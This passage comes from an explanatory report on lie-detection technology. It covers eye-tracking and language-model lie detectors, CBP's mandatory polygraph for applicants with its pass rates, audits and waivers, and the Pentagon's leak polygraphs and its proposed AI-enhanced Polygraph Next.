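Celniak and colleagues, a different group, compared two versions of the concealed information test in the Kraków mock-theft study (Scientific Reports, 2026). The eye-tracking version correctly classified 37 of 39 volunteers and the polygraph version 30 of 34, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the eye-tracking version, the researchers showed four pictures at once for 7.5 seconds, such as a key, a lockpick, a magnetic chip and a door code. They tested seven details of the theft, with three rounds for each. The thieves tended to look at the correct picture longer and more often, though the two groups overlapped a great deal.

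The polygraph version covered only four details and showed its pictures one at a time. Its score used only sweating, not breathing or blood pressure, while the eye-tracking software combined many measures. Ashcroft (2026), in *Does Eye Tracking Really Outperform the Polygraph?*, therefore argues that the study did not compare one sensor with another. Ashcroft is a polygraph examiner and has an interest in the answer, but Celniak and colleagues also list the difference in presentation as a limitation of their study. Their stronger practical findings are that eye tracking took 10 minutes instead of 30 and produced a usable recording for everyone.

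The researchers suggest border control and personnel selection as possible uses. But a concealed information test needs a detail that only a guilty person would recognise, such as a stolen key, and an officer has none to show an ordinary traveller. The software also cannot calculate its inputs without knowing which picture is right, because it divides the time spent on that picture by the total time spent on right and wrong pictures. The volunteers had handled the objects just before the test, and the software had trained on data from other people who had committed exactly the same theft. The software might do well with suspects in a burglary if police had kept the details secret, but a new burglary would need new pictures and probably new validation.

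Other eye-tracking results are weaker. *Eye Movements as Indicators of Deception* used data from 87 people at a computer and 37 facing an experimenter, all of whom had picked a card. Its models distinguished people revealing their card from people hiding it with at most 74 per cent accuracy, and reached at most 49 per cent on a harder version of the task.

### How a verdict changes accusations

A lie detector at a border would normally advise an officer, so its effect depends on how the officer responds. von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, studied this with written statements about weekend plans. They collected one true and one false statement from each of 768 people and trained a language model on them. In held-out tests, the model was 67 per cent accurate, catching 81 per cent of the lies but also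 flagging 47 per cent of the true statements.

Another 2,040 people each judged one statement. They knew that half of all the statements were lies, that a correct answer would earn them 50 pence, and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. One group had no algorithm and another saw its verdict automatically. People in the remaining two groups could pay 5 pence for the verdict, but in one of these groups nobody who asked received it. The published percentages give these counts for each group of 510:

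| Group | Right accusations | Wrong accusations | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No algorithm | 40 | 58 | 46% |
| Asked for verdict, never received it | 55 | 63 | 48% |
| Saw verdict automatically | 94 | 61 | 56% |
| Received verdict if they asked | 83 | 79 | 51% |

The second and last rows include people who did not ask for the algorithm's verdict. About a third of those given the choice asked for it. People who asked but did not receive the verdict accused the writer 28 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for those who asked and received it. Since both groups had asked, the difference probably comes from the verdict rather than a more suspicious temperament. When the algorithm classified a statement as a lie, 85 per cent of the people who had asked for the verdict made the accusation, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw it automatically.

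Without help, people left most lies unchallenged. Showing everyone the algorithm's verdict more than doubled the correct accusations and added only three wrong ones, so the extra accusations are a benefit when half the statements are lies. If only one traveller in 1,000 were lying, an algorithm with the same error rates would flag about 4,700 of every 10,000 people, nearly all of them honest. An officer who followed it as readily as the people who paid for its verdict would accuse thousands of honest travellers.

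Human review also reduced accuracy. The people who saw the verdict automatically were 56 per cent accurate, well below the algorithm's 67 per cent, because they often overruled it. Loconte (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection*, similarly found that people's use of algorithmic predictions either made the results worse or did not help. Border officers have training and can ask further questions, which these judges could not. But an agency that relies on officers to catch the software's mistakes needs to test the officers and the software together.

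### The case for expecting real gains

Researchers who expect real progress can cite that experiment. The algorithm was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the unaided judges, and the comparison is fair because both assessed statements from the same collection.

They can also point out that the field has had very little data. *DecepGPT* (2026) introduces a dataset of only 1,695 samples, taken from versions of one television game show in four countries, and calls it the largest collection of deception recorded outside a laboratory. The paper reports the best results so far both within and across datasets, with better transfer between cultures. Its training method discourages the model from relying on a single shortcut in the picture or the sound. If weak signs of lying exist, larger and more varied datasets should help a model find the ones that hold up in new data.

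Combining signals may also help, and *A review on multimodal approaches for deception detection* argues that it improves accuracy. The gain depends on whether the signals misjudge different people. In *EyeDetect vs a Traditional Polygraph Examination*, Ashcroft gives an example in which one test misses 17 per cent of liars and another misses 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, only 3.4 per cent of liars pass both. But tiredness or trouble understanding the questions could affect both tests at once, and then more liars would pass both. Flagging everyone who fails either test also combines the false alarms of the two tests.

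Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, told MIT Technology Review that software may recognise facial expressions better than people do without anyone knowing whether those expressions reveal deceit. Silent Talker's developers reply that good predictions need no theory. That is fair for a narrow task with the same questions, similar people and reliable labels. Von Schenk and colleagues similarly say that an algorithm can be tested and certified for one specific use.

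Customs is probably the best place to collect the missing ground truth. An agency could get most of it by recording interviews with randomly chosen travellers and searching every one of them, regardless of the software's results. This would be expensive, because if one traveller in 1,000 carried contraband, finding 500 smugglers would take about half a million searches. No such search exists for loyalty screening, so the Pentagon's scoring algorithms will have to be trained on some other record of who was lying.

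## Polygraphs for border officers and Pentagon staff, 2010 to 2026

When CBP tried the AVATAR kiosk in Nogales at the end of 2011, Congress had also ordered it to polygraph everyone who applied to be an officer. CBP never adopted the kiosk, but the polygraph requirement is still in force. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2024) counts 30 federal agencies that use the polygraph. Since 2025 the Pentagon has increasingly used the polygraph to look for the sources of press leaks, and has asked Congress for money to modernise it.

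### The Anti-Border Corruption Act

The Anti-Border Corruption Act of 2010 requires every applicant for a law enforcement job at CBP to take a polygraph test before being hired. The requirement covers Border Patrol agents, the officers who staff the crossings, and air and marine agents. Congress wanted to keep out people likely to take bribes or abuse their power. Fewer than 15 per cent of CBP's applicants had taken the test in 2009, according to the Act's findings, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces.

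CBP told a Senate committee that fewer than 1 per cent of applicants who passed a polygraph later failed their background investigation, compared with about 22 per cent of those who had not taken one. According to FAS, a background investigation cost about $3,200, so the agency expected to save money by using the polygraph to screen out unsuitable applicants first.

This comparison is better evidence than most in the field. If the polygraph had rejected people at random, those who passed would have failed their background investigations as often as everyone else. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and investigators who know that someone passed a polygraph may investigate that person less thoroughly.

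Later figures also fit the claim poorly. *Most Complaints about CBP's Polygraph Program Are Ambiguous or Unfounded* (2018), an audit by the DHS inspector general, breaks down where applicants left the hiring process in 2016. About 13 per cent reached the polygraph. Of all applicants, 10 per cent left at that stage and another 1 per cent, roughly a third of those remaining, left at the background investigation. The figures are rounded and may include people who withdrew, but they are hard to reconcile with a background investigation failure rate below 1 per cent.

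The expected saving looks doubtful too. CBP spent $72.3 million on testing about 33,000 applicants between fiscal years 2013 and 2016, or $2,200 each. Only 28 per cent passed, so each pass cost nearly $7,900. Adding a background investigation at the 2010 price brings the cost of clearing one applicant to about $11,000. Without the polygraph, and with 22 per cent failing the investigation, it would have been about $4,100. An investigation would have to cost roughly $28,000 before the polygraph saved money. A better argument for the test is that a corrupt officer can do far more than $28,000 of damage.

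### Pass rates and changes to the test

Most of CBP's applicants do not pass. GAO compared the agency's pass rates with those of three others that test their applicants:

| Agency | Fiscal years | Average or range of pass rates |
|---|---|---:|
| CBP | 2015–2017 | 25% |
| CBP | 2018 to March 2024 | 28–40% |
| Secret Service | 2018–2023 | 36% |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | 2018–2023 | 56% |
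| FBI | 2018–2023 | 66% |

Polygraph pass rates were lowest in 2016, at 21 per cent for would-be CBP officers and 22 per cent for would-be Border Patrol agents, according to an earlier audit, GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2018). GAO cautions that agencies' applicants differ in age, education and experience, and that agencies test them at different stages. CBP also objected to comparisons between agencies in a statement to Fox News.

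Some applicants get different results from different agencies. One man told Fox News that he had failed tests for CBP and the Secret Service but passed one for the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, and called the polygraph "high-tech voodoo". Union officials told GAO about applicants who had failed at CBP but passed elsewhere. These cases suggest inconsistency but don't measure it, because agencies ask different questions and nobody has counted the people whose results agreed.

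In 2017 CBP began piloting the Test for Espionage, Sabotage, and Corruption in place of its Law Enforcement Pre-employment Test. Officials said the new test concentrated on serious crimes. More people passed, and the average examination fell from 5.1 hours to 4.3, partly because examiners had begun stopping some tests early. The pass rate alone cannot show whether the new test failed fewer honest people or let more liars through.

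CBP changed the test again in 2023. It separated questions about drugs from those about serious crime, and gave applicants for more senior grades a shorter test covering only counterintelligence. In May 2023 it also reduced the period for which marijuana use barred an applicant from two years to 90 days, and in April 2024 it stopped treating even recent use as automatically disqualifying. About half of the applicants live in states where marijuana is legal. Applicants can now pass after admitting marijuana use that would previously have disqualified them, so a rise in the pass rate does not necessarily mean that the polygraph has become more accurate.

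### What the inspectors found

*CBP Spends Millions Conducting Polygraph Examinations on Unsuitable Applicants* (2017), the DHS inspector general's first report on the programme, found that over four years CBP spent about $5.1 million completing more than 2,300 tests on applicants who had already admitted something disqualifying in the pre-test interview. After one man admitted taking part in the gang rape of an unconscious woman, the examiner took a written statement and then continued the examination for five hours.

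In 2015 CBP set up a system that let examiners telephone an adjudicator, the official who decides whether an applicant is suitable, but examiners often ignored it. The agency made the call compulsory in 2017. The share of applicants who needed further testing then fell from 23 per cent to 14 per cent by 2023.

The 2018 audit examined 157 complaints about the polygraph programme and described 96 per cent of them as unfounded or ambiguous, but 130 of the complaints were too vague to check. The auditors checked the other 27, mostly by listening to recordings, and found that six were true. CBP had dealt adequately with only one of those six. Recordings can show that an examiner was rude, but they seldom show whether the applicant was lying.

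The auditors also found that colleagues reviewing a result could discuss it with one another or with the examiner before reaching their own view. CBP changed its procedure in September 2017 to require independent reviews. Its officials told GAO that the reviewer now disagrees with the examiner about 8 per cent of the time. This low rate suggests consistency, but it is little evidence that the results are accurate.

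### Waivers and the hiring drive

In December 2016 Congress let CBP waive the polygraph for some veterans with a current top secret clearance. By 2023 the agency had granted more than 900 of these waivers and accepted about 200 polygraph results from other federal agencies.

In June 2017 the House of Representatives voted 282 to 137 to extend the waivers to more applicants from the police and the military, according to The Washington Post's *House passes bill to allow some border and customs job applicants*. A Senate report on a similar bill said the polygraph was hampering recruitment while CBP had some 2,900 vacancies, according to FEDweek. Immigrant advocates feared the waivers would lead to corruption and abuse. The wider waivers did not become law.

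Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona tried again with the U.S. Senate's *Border Patrol Recruitment Enhancement Act* (2025). The bill would cover experienced police officers who had passed a polygraph for their current job within ten years, and federal officers and military personnel with high-level background checks. It had made no progress by May 2026, according to congress.wiki's *Border Patrol Recruitment Enhancement Act*.

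CBP has grown despite the polygraph, though the test may have made that growth slower and more expensive. In June 2026 the agency had a record 21,471 Border Patrol agents and was aiming for 25,000, with incentives of up to $60,000, according to Fox News' *CBP touts historic milestone, pushes for even larger workforce* (2026).

### The case for confessions and deterrence

Many examiners defend the polygraph for reasons that do not depend on its accuracy. Thomas Mauriello, who conducted about 1,200 tests for the Pentagon, told NPR that it is most effective at getting people to confess or disclose something.

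CBP's records support him. At least 39 per cent of the applicants who failed between fiscal year 2018 and March 2024 had admitted something disqualifying. Between 2019 and 2023 the agency referred about 1,800 admissions to other law enforcement bodies. Officials said these involved activity that posed an imminent danger and excluded minor offences such as marijuana use. Earlier applicants had admitted to drug smuggling and human trafficking. America's Voice, an immigrant advocacy group that wanted to keep the test, cited a report of applicants who confessed to molesting children and to kidnapping hostages for ransom.

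A background investigator who relies on records and references could easily miss a crime that nobody reported. Without the polygraph, some of these people might now be armed officers.

The polygraph may also deter people with something to hide from applying. A smuggling organisation that wants an accomplice at a border crossing has to find someone willing to sit through the examination. The agency cannot count applications it never received, so this benefit could be large without appearing in any statistics.

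CBP also benefits from a higher base rate than the weapons laboratories, because drug use and undisclosed crime are far more common than spying. Suppose that 22 per cent of applicants are hiding something disqualifying, the share who used to fail background investigations. Suppose also that the test is right 80 per cent of the time for both liars and truthful people, which is Grubin's estimate for screening. Among 1,000 applicants, 176 liars and 156 truthful people would fail, so more than half of the failures would be correct. An agency with plenty of applicants might accept that, since turning away an honest applicant does less harm than hiring a corrupt one.

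### Would an inert machine do as well?

The National Research Council accepted in 2003 that people make admissions during polygraph tests, but said that any technique will lead to admissions if people believe that it catches liars and that getting caught has serious consequences. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is a polygraph.

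The timing of applicants' admissions at CBP supports the council's view. In the inspector general's sample of 380 examinations, 71 applicants, or 19 per cent, made disqualifying admissions in the interview before the test. In CBP's own 2015 study, the share was 21 per cent. Of all examinations in those years, 26 per cent had a disqualifying admission as their recorded result. The categories may not match exactly, but a large part of the admissions, perhaps most, came before the instrument had recorded anything, so the accuracy of the charts cannot explain them. Mauriello told NPR that more people had confessed to him before he put the attachments on than after.

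Defenders can reply that an inert box would not fool people for long, because CBP tests thousands of applicants a year and they would tell each other. The council expected that evidence against a technique would eventually make it less useful. A real polygraph, with a century of publicity behind it, may sustain a belief in its accuracy that a fake one could not. If the polygraph works this way, its benefit depends on people thinking it is more accurate than it is.

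The charts could make a difference after the test, when the examiner presses the applicant about a reaction. Brian O'Neill, who took about a dozen polygraph tests in 27 years at the CIA, describes this kind of questioning in Defense One's *The Trump administration’s lie-detector campaign is more likely to hurt than help*. An examiner suggests that a chart looks odd, and a strong candidate volunteers a minor security lapse or some drug use from decades earlier. Accurate charts should help examiners press the applicants who are hiding something. Nobody has established that using the charts works better for this than picking a question at random and claiming to have seen a reaction.

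CBP could test whether the full polygraph examination draws more admissions than a thorough interview by randomly assigning applicants to one or the other and warning those interviewed that investigators will check their answers. In 2017 the inspector general recommended a security interview well before the polygraph, mainly to save money, and other law enforcement agencies already held one. CBP agreed that this was best practice but proposed to spend nearly 18 months studying whether it was feasible, although its own 2015 study had already recommended it.

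Deterrence is harder to test, and the National Research Council found no direct scientific evidence for it. The applicants who confessed to serious crimes had applied despite the polygraph, so it does not deter everyone. Gallego's bill would require GAO to compare the disciplinary records of officers hired with waivers with those of officers who passed the polygraph. The comparison would be useful, but people eligible for waivers have already been through other checks and might behave better or worse for that reason.

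### Applicants who admit nothing

The confessions do not justify rejecting people who fail and confess to nothing. In fiscal years 2013 to 2016, 46 of every 100 applicants failed or had inconclusive results, with no disqualifying admission recorded as the outcome. If 22 of every 100 applicants would have failed a background investigation, and all 22 were among those 46, the other 24 would have passed it. Some of the 24 may have been hiding things that no investigator would have found, but the figure suggests that the test turned away many applicants against whom the agency had no other evidence.

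The overall failure rate supports the same conclusion. Under the assumptions that favoured CBP, about 33 of every 100 applicants should have failed, but about 67 did not pass between 2018 and early 2024. Either far more applicants were hiding something than background investigators used to find, or the test fails truthful people much more often than one time in five. CBP's data do not show which, because the agency does not normally review failed examinations for admissions. Officials told GAO that CBP cannot hire these applicants anyway, so a review would only prolong the process.

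About 23,000 applicants passed CBP's polygraph in fiscal years 2018 to 2023, which implies that roughly 46,000 did not. If 39 per cent of those made disqualifying admissions, some 28,000 had no recorded disqualifying admission. They can try again after two years. CBP could treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, as the National Research Council advised, and still reject anyone who makes a disqualifying admission. It would have to pay for more background investigations, but it would still get the admissions, which are the best argument for the test.

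### Polygraphs and press leaks

In March 2025 the Pentagon's chief of staff, Joe Kasper, announced that an investigation into leaks would use polygraphs. The FBI confirmed in April that it had begun testing employees who might have passed information to the press, and DHS told NPR that it "can, should, and will polygraph personnel".

The Pentagon widened its search for leakers in 2026. By September it had given polygraph tests to some 50 officers of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military commanders, according to the New York Times. The tests followed news coverage of how far the war with Iran had depleted American weapons stockpiles, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Pentagon Seeks $30.3 Million for AI-Enhanced Lie Detector* (2026).

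The polygraph suits a leak investigation better than a general loyalty check, because the examiner can ask about a known event, in this case a particular article, and only a limited number of people had the information. But if one of the 50 officers was the source and the test was 80 per cent accurate, about ten of the other 49 would also fail. If the source was someone else, every failure would be a false alarm. The more reliable concealed information test would be hard to use here, because the article had made the secret details public and many of the officers probably knew them from their work.

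Investigators could treat the ten or so failures as leads and look for other evidence, such as contacts with the reporter. Alan Saquella, a polygraph examiner who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told NPR that the test can help in this way but should not decide the matter alone. He also warned that testing people at random wastes resources and damages morale. O'Neill expects such campaigns to discourage candour inside agencies without stopping leaks. After the Joint Staff tests, he again called the polygraph "more theater than fact" (O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*). Officers who fear the test may talk less to reporters, but also less to their superiors about problems such as low stockpiles.

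### Polygraph Next

The Pentagon's plan to modernise the polygraph, called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next, is in the 2027 budget request of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the federal government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that the agency wants $30.3 million over five years, starting with $6.42 million in 2027. Congress had not approved the money by late September 2026.

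The request covers sensors that work at a distance, scoring by machine learning, and software to help examiners reach decisions. DCSA would use the results to vet staff and to detect "insider threats", meaning employees who might betray secrets or do other harm. The agency also plans cloud storage and data analysis tools to refine the software.

Some of the sensors already exist as prototypes. In 2023 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose two companies to build them, Presage Technologies and Altec Research. Stanciuc reports that Presage uses ordinary cameras to detect a person's pulse and breathing. Altec has a prototype that tracks head movements, facial skin temperature and pore activity, much as the thermal cameras and the abandoned RED-FLAG project did.

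Universities including Columbia and Maryland were to evaluate the prototypes over about two years, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors. The universities would check the prototypes against health care industry standards, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and its requirements for fielding equipment. A camera that meets a medical standard for measuring the pulse may still be useless for detecting lies.

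Standoff sensing might also fail to prompt confessions, the polygraph's best-supported benefit. People confess because they know they are being tested and fear the result. A camera that took readings without their knowledge would not pressure them, so it would be useful only if the readings revealed deceit. The budget request does not say that DCSA would use the sensors secretly, and a visible camera might frighten people as much as the polygraph's wires do.

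Machine learning has a better theoretical case. The National Research Council thought software could use more of the information in a polygraph chart than a human scorer does and weigh it more sensibly, but expected only a modest gain. It also warned that the problems of computer scoring might multiply in systems that combined polygraph results with other data.

To train the software, DCSA needs to know who was lying, and existing records don't reliably show this. CBP alone has tens of thousands of examinations, but its record of admissions is incomplete, and examiners press people hardest after their charts have suggested deception. A program trained on those admissions could learn which charts lead to an interrogation rather than which ones indicate lying.

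According to Stanciuc, experts told MIT Technology Review that AI would add uncertainty to an already weak test. Sternstein (2026) reports similar criticisms from scientists, AI auditors and national security lawyers in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*. They warned that software for judging voices, faces and patterns of speech had no scientific backing and would compound errors. They also feared for civil liberties, because people who need a security clearance have few ways to challenge a decision.

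Sternstein had obtained declassified slides. Together with earlier Pentagon statements, they indicated that as of July 2026 the department was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When she asked about the criticisms, DCSA replied on 30 September that active research for its "Modernizing Polygraph" effort did not include generative AI, large language models, micro-expressions, facial expression coding or "vocal analyses". DCSA said it would keep monitoring such technologies in case they became useful.

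The reply rules out some of the methods with the worst record, including voice analysis, which JASON had called useless. It would still allow the cameras and scoring software in the budget request, neither of which needs a language model. The slides had also described other kinds of AI model for finding signs of deception in speech and writing, and DCSA did not say what had happened to them.
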